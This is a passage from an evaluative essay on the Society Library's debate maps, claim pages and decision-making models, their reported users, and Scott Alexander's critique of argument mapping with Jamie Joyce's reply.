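| Visual map | Follow links from the question down to the evidence | A readable view of the whole |
| Searchable library | Look up a claim or a topic | Much of the dispute around each result |
| Society Library Papers | Read a document and click on a sentence to see the arguments for and against it | Some of the cross-links, because a document runs in one order |
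| Claim page | See the sources, wordings, arguments and media for one claim | How the claim compares with others on the same question |
| Decision-making model | Vote on each argument for and against a choice | Anything that doesn't bear on that choice |

Papers are probably the easiest format for newcomers, who can read a sentence and move on without learning how the graph works. When Joyce shared the nuclear map on Hacker News as JamieTheJoyce, she linked to this "document" version as another way to view it.

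A reader can go from a sentence in a Paper to the page for that claim, which Joyce compares to a miniature Wikipedia article. The page lists a quotation from each source in which analysts found the claim, with some of the surrounding text. Readers don't have to see the sources if they don't want to, and no bracketed numbers interrupt the Paper's text.

Joyce told Rutt that the library doesn't have to choose between sources, except perhaps to decide which goes first, and that readers could filter and sort the list. Rutt wasn't convinced that this helps. He said that reading seven papers to find the one that bears on a single sentence is a lot of work, and that a good academic author does it for the reader. Joyce replied that her mission was different, and that readers could decide for themselves whether to open the list. Rutt's argument is stronger, because nine quotations might come from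 one study and eight news stories about it, and a reader who doesn't open them could easily mistake repetition for independent support. Joyce says the organisation labels evidence by type, which would help if the labels separate original research from reports of it.

She has also tried to bring claim pages to people who would never visit her website. She suggested to some people at Wikipedia, though not its leaders, that its articles could link to a page for each disputed claim. Nothing had come of this by late 2022. Part of her concern was that Google takes many of its quick answers from Wikipedia. She told Rutt that, as a test, she had edited Wikipedia pages and managed to make Google's top answer wrong.

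### Decision-making models

A decision-making model is a reduced version of a map for someone who has to choose between options. It sets out the arguments on each side under headings such as economics and the environment. The user casts a "micro-vote" on each argument in turn. At the end, the model shows how the user judged each part of the issue, and separates their view of the idea from their view of the plans for carrying it out. Joyce does it this way because people normally weigh arguments "in the black box of their own minds", where they can't easily notice a bias or a logical mistake.

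Suppose a town council is deciding whether to buy electric buses. One member thinks the town can't afford them. Another likes the idea but distrusts the supplier. Both would vote no, so an ordinary vote would hide their different reasons. A decision-making model could show that the second member might agree if the council found another supplier.

Joyce also says the model gives people a result, "here is your decision", but doesn't explain how the micro-votes combine. A simple count would work badly. The member worried about money might accept four small arguments for the buses and one against, that the purchase would bankrupt the town, and the count would still favour the buses. Analysts could also change the result by splitting "cheaper to run" into separate arguments about fuel and repairs. Users could give each argument a weight, but then the result would depend mostly on the weights.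 The breakdown is therefore probably more useful than the final result.

The Society Library builds these models for clients and also offers toolkits, according to *City level decision making tool* (2024), an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide directory. The entry lists digitising the models and linking them to the debate maps as an aim, so the two were apparently still separate in early 2024. A council member who doubted an argument in the model may have had no direct way to trace it to its source.

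### Who has used the work

Joyce's list of clients and contacts is impressive for such a small organisation, but she is the only source for much of it. The city work has the most documentation. FWD50's *More logical decisions in local gov* (2021), the abstract of a talk by Joyce, describes a divided city council that used a decision-making model for a major local decision. It says such a model can draw on internal memos, recorded interviews, newspaper coverage and emails. It doesn't name the city or the issue, and it reads like Joyce's own account. In her 2026 reply to Alexander, Joyce says a mediator brought in the Society Library to help cities make ballot decisions, which may or may not include the same case.

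Civic Tech Field Guide reports that someone called the tool's impact "mindset shattering", but doesn't name the person. The listing is also labelled "claimed", which suggests that the organisation contributed to it. You Are Not So Smart links to a Society Library page about a "town hall experiment" but gives no results. None of this shows whether a council's decision changed or improved.

Joyce's reply is the only source for several of the most striking uses, which remain unconfirmed. She says that a senator and a think tank asked the organisation what policy they should pass, that OpenAI's policy team asked it for maps, and that xAI asked it to present its methods. She doesn't give dates, name the senator, or say whether OpenAI received or used any maps. The claims about AI companies are at least plausible. In 2022 she told Rutt that other groups building language models, though not OpenAI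 directly, had asked her for data, apparently the sort of government documents she was collecting at the Internet Archive.

Joyce's work for the Archive is well documented because the Archive has published her posts about it. There is also outside evidence of interest from universities. Heterodox Academy, which promotes open inquiry and a wider range of viewpoints in higher education, announced an online demonstration for its members in *Jamie Joyce from Society Library* (2025). Joyce says more than 30 university students have learned her methods, while Deep Tech Week mentions students from 32 institutions. These may be two versions of the same figure. She also says university libraries have asked to offer her mapping software, but she doesn't name them.

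### The AI collection

The Society Library announced its map of AI safety arguments in March 2023, judging by a link in Filmer's post. That June it was holding Tuesday-night hackathons at the Internet Archive's building in San Francisco, where people tried using AI to collect and map knowledge. Joyce hoped the map would help new researchers learn the field faster, according to Foresight Institute's summary of her talk. This is a sensible use for a debate map, since newcomers often can't tell which arguments already have well-known replies.

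The size of the finished collection is unclear. In her 2026 reply, Joyce imagines an AI lab trying to learn which of "eleven distinct positions on AI development" its users would want as its policy. The number probably comes from the organisation's own map, since it is so specific.

### Alexander's case against argument maps

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and awards grants through it, says he always turns down projects that promise to map arguments or "solve debate". He has seen a dozen fail. His 2026 post mainly criticises apps that help people argue with each other online, and doesn't name the Society Library. Joyce agrees with him about most such projects, and says she has made or looked at about 168 of them. Her reply asks for grant money, so she has a stake in the argument. Claude reworded the reply, so its arguments reflect her views more reliably than its jokes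 do.

Alexander's main example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if everyone accepted it, they couldn't conclude that lockdowns were bad without knowing how much damage a particular lockdown did, what its other costs and benefits were, and how to compare one person's loss with another's gain. Someone who objected to lockdowns on civil rights grounds could still reject the whole calculation. A diagram with an arrow from "lockdowns hurt the economy" to "lockdowns are bad" leaves all of this out. Alexander thinks using such a diagram to structure one's thinking would do far more harm than good.

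Joyce answers that a real debate map includes all these further questions. Each one becomes a node with its own evidence and objections, and the links between nodes can express much more than strict logical proof. This deals with the complaint that maps are too simple. A map can contain the economic estimates, the health estimates and the civil rights objection, and show that the objection doesn't depend on the estimates.

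But Alexander's example is also about weighing pros and cons, and a map can list them all without helping anyone decide which matter most. Joyce says her software can express the mathematics of probability too, so people could use the map's contents in a Bayesian calculation, which updates the probability of a claim as evidence comes in. This would be harder than she makes it sound. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a reactor has a serious flaw, then reads a study whose result is three times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't. The odds become 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If the map also contains two reports that merely repeat the study, and the software treats all three as independent, the odds become 27 to 1, or 96 per cent. The calculation's accuracy therefore depends on how well analysts record which evidence depends on which, and a large map would need thousands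 of such judgements.

Values can't come from the evidence. Joyce proposes searching a map for policies that have strong evidence behind them and avoid value conflicts nobody can reconcile. She calls this "scaled democratic reasoning" and is still looking for funds to study it. In some disputes, there may be no such policy.

Alexander also argues that disagreements rarely come down to a factual error or a fallacy. When one of their facts is refuted, people usually fall back on other reasons. He describes a panel on why people disagree about AI risk, where the best explanation anyone found was that people weigh evidence differently. Some put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI would rapidly improve itself. Others distrust theoretical arguments and expect very rapid change to be rare.

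Joyce concedes this point, but it is a weaker objection to her work than it would be to a tool for catching errors. A map could record "theoretical arguments are a poor guide to how fast technology changes" as a claim, then link it to every argument that depends on it. Readers would still disagree about the claim, but they might discover that it was the source of 20 apparently separate disagreements.

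Joyce's answer to the charge that big maps are unwieldy is weaker. She says they are big because public debates are big, and compares Alexander's five-circle diagram to a stick figure and her own maps to an MRI scan. She adds that nobody can hold a thousand-node argument in their head, so people need to write it down, as mathematicians and engineers do. These are reasons to store the whole debate, but they don't explain how a reader finds the dozen nodes that matter. Readers need something like the radiologist's report that usually comes with an MRI scan. Joyce complains that people who look at her small demonstration maps "just see circles" and won't sit through 40 minutes of explanation, but a format that needs that much explanation is hard to read, even if the explanation is good.

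Joyce's best reply to critics is about demand. Alexander says that people online want to take quick shots at their opponents, and hardly anyone is looking for a more careful way to argue. A debating app also needs two willing people with opposing views at about the same time, which makes it as hard to launch as a dating app. Joyce says her users are people who have to understand a dispute or decide something about it, such as council members, mediators, policy analysts and students, rather than the people arguing. She compares a map to a trial record, which is more for the judge, the jury and later readers than for the lawyers. A library doesn't need to match people up, and a single council member could find a map useful even if no arguer ever opened it.

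It is still unclear how many such people would use a map. Joyce thinks the skill should be standard in schools and government, but admits that "people will only do it when forced". For busy clients, she is happy to turn a map into a report, a draft law or a chatbot. The map then serves as an auditable record of the research behind the product.

That is a good use for something few people read, if somebody does audit it. Checking one quotation against an archived page is quick, but checking whether the analysts missed an important argument could take almost as long as the original research. In 2022 Joyce described a long-term plan for a "twin system", in which her staff and members of the public would do the same work separately. This would be a much more serious audit than leaving the record open for inspection, but the organisation would have to recruit enough volunteers.

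Alexander's last objection is that two thousand years of arguing have produced no successful tool of this kind. Joyce cites Plato's dialogues, legal records and Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*, which is a series of objections, replies and resolutions. These show that people have long found it useful to record disputes in an orderly way, but they are prose, and Aquinas resolves each question himself, which the Society Library refuses to do. Her better example is Wikipedia, a reference work on contested subjects that volunteers built and huge numbers of people use. It gives readers a short summary in ordinary sentences, though, so its success is more encouraging for Papers than for the graph.

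### What other people say

Joyce's interviewers have mostly been friendly. You Are Not So Smart presents her databases as something a committee could use to make better decisions, but its notes don't give an example of one that has. The discussion under Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten is more mixed, but it is about argument maps in general.

One commenter there thought a shared map lets people leave a point for later without worrying that they'll lose it. It also shows them how large the disagreement is, so conceding one point feels less like giving up the whole argument. These benefits mainly help people who are arguing with each other, whom Joyce says she isn't trying to serve.

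A more relevant exchange began with a dispute over whether renewable energy makes gas plants burn more fuel. One reader said that analysing the data would take hours or days, which was far too much effort to answer a casual comment, but might be worth doing once if the answer went into a popular map where everyone could find it. Another suggested keeping the best failed arguments on display, so that newcomers could skip to the point where each one fails. This is close to Joyce's case for including the flat-Earth debate. But a map saves time only if it is popular enough for people to know the answer is there.

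The sharpest criticism came from a reader who said that most people distrust a very long chain of reasoning that leads to a strange conclusion, even when they can't find the mistake. More words are unlikely to help someone who already feels overwhelmed, and a map with thousands of entries could easily overwhelm a sceptical reader. Papers may reduce the problem by showing one sentence at a time.

People who have discussed Kialo on other forums raise more practical complaints. They say it is hard to tell which arguments matter, that some pages have too many objections while others miss obvious ones, and that ordinary prose is more pleasant to read. The Society Library's paid analysts and linked sources should help with missing objections, but they don't help readers much in picking out the important arguments, because the organisation avoids ranking arguments by how convincing they are.

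Some also expect language models to make such sites unnecessary, since a chatbot can produce arguments for and against almost anything on request. Joyce writes that it would be "mission accomplished" if language models could do the whole inquiry reliably and leave a record that others could check, but she wonders whether the companies would have a reason to build that.

### Effects on readers

Joyce told Rutt that she wanted to measure whether the library makes people less polarised. She thought reading an opposing view on a neutral page might be less aggravating than hearing it from an opponent on Twitter. That seems likely, but reading almost anything is calmer than a Twitter argument. A harder test would compare the library with a good briefing on the same subject that takes the same time to read.

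In her 2026 reply, she doesn't cite any such measurement. She offers the students' remark that learning the method gave them "new sight", which is encouraging, but those students were making maps. Someone who draws even a small map has to find the premises, word them and decide how they connect, and may learn a lot from the effort. A reader of the Diablo Canyon map gets the finished links without doing that work. So even if drawing maps reliably taught students to reason better, a council member might learn little from reading one.
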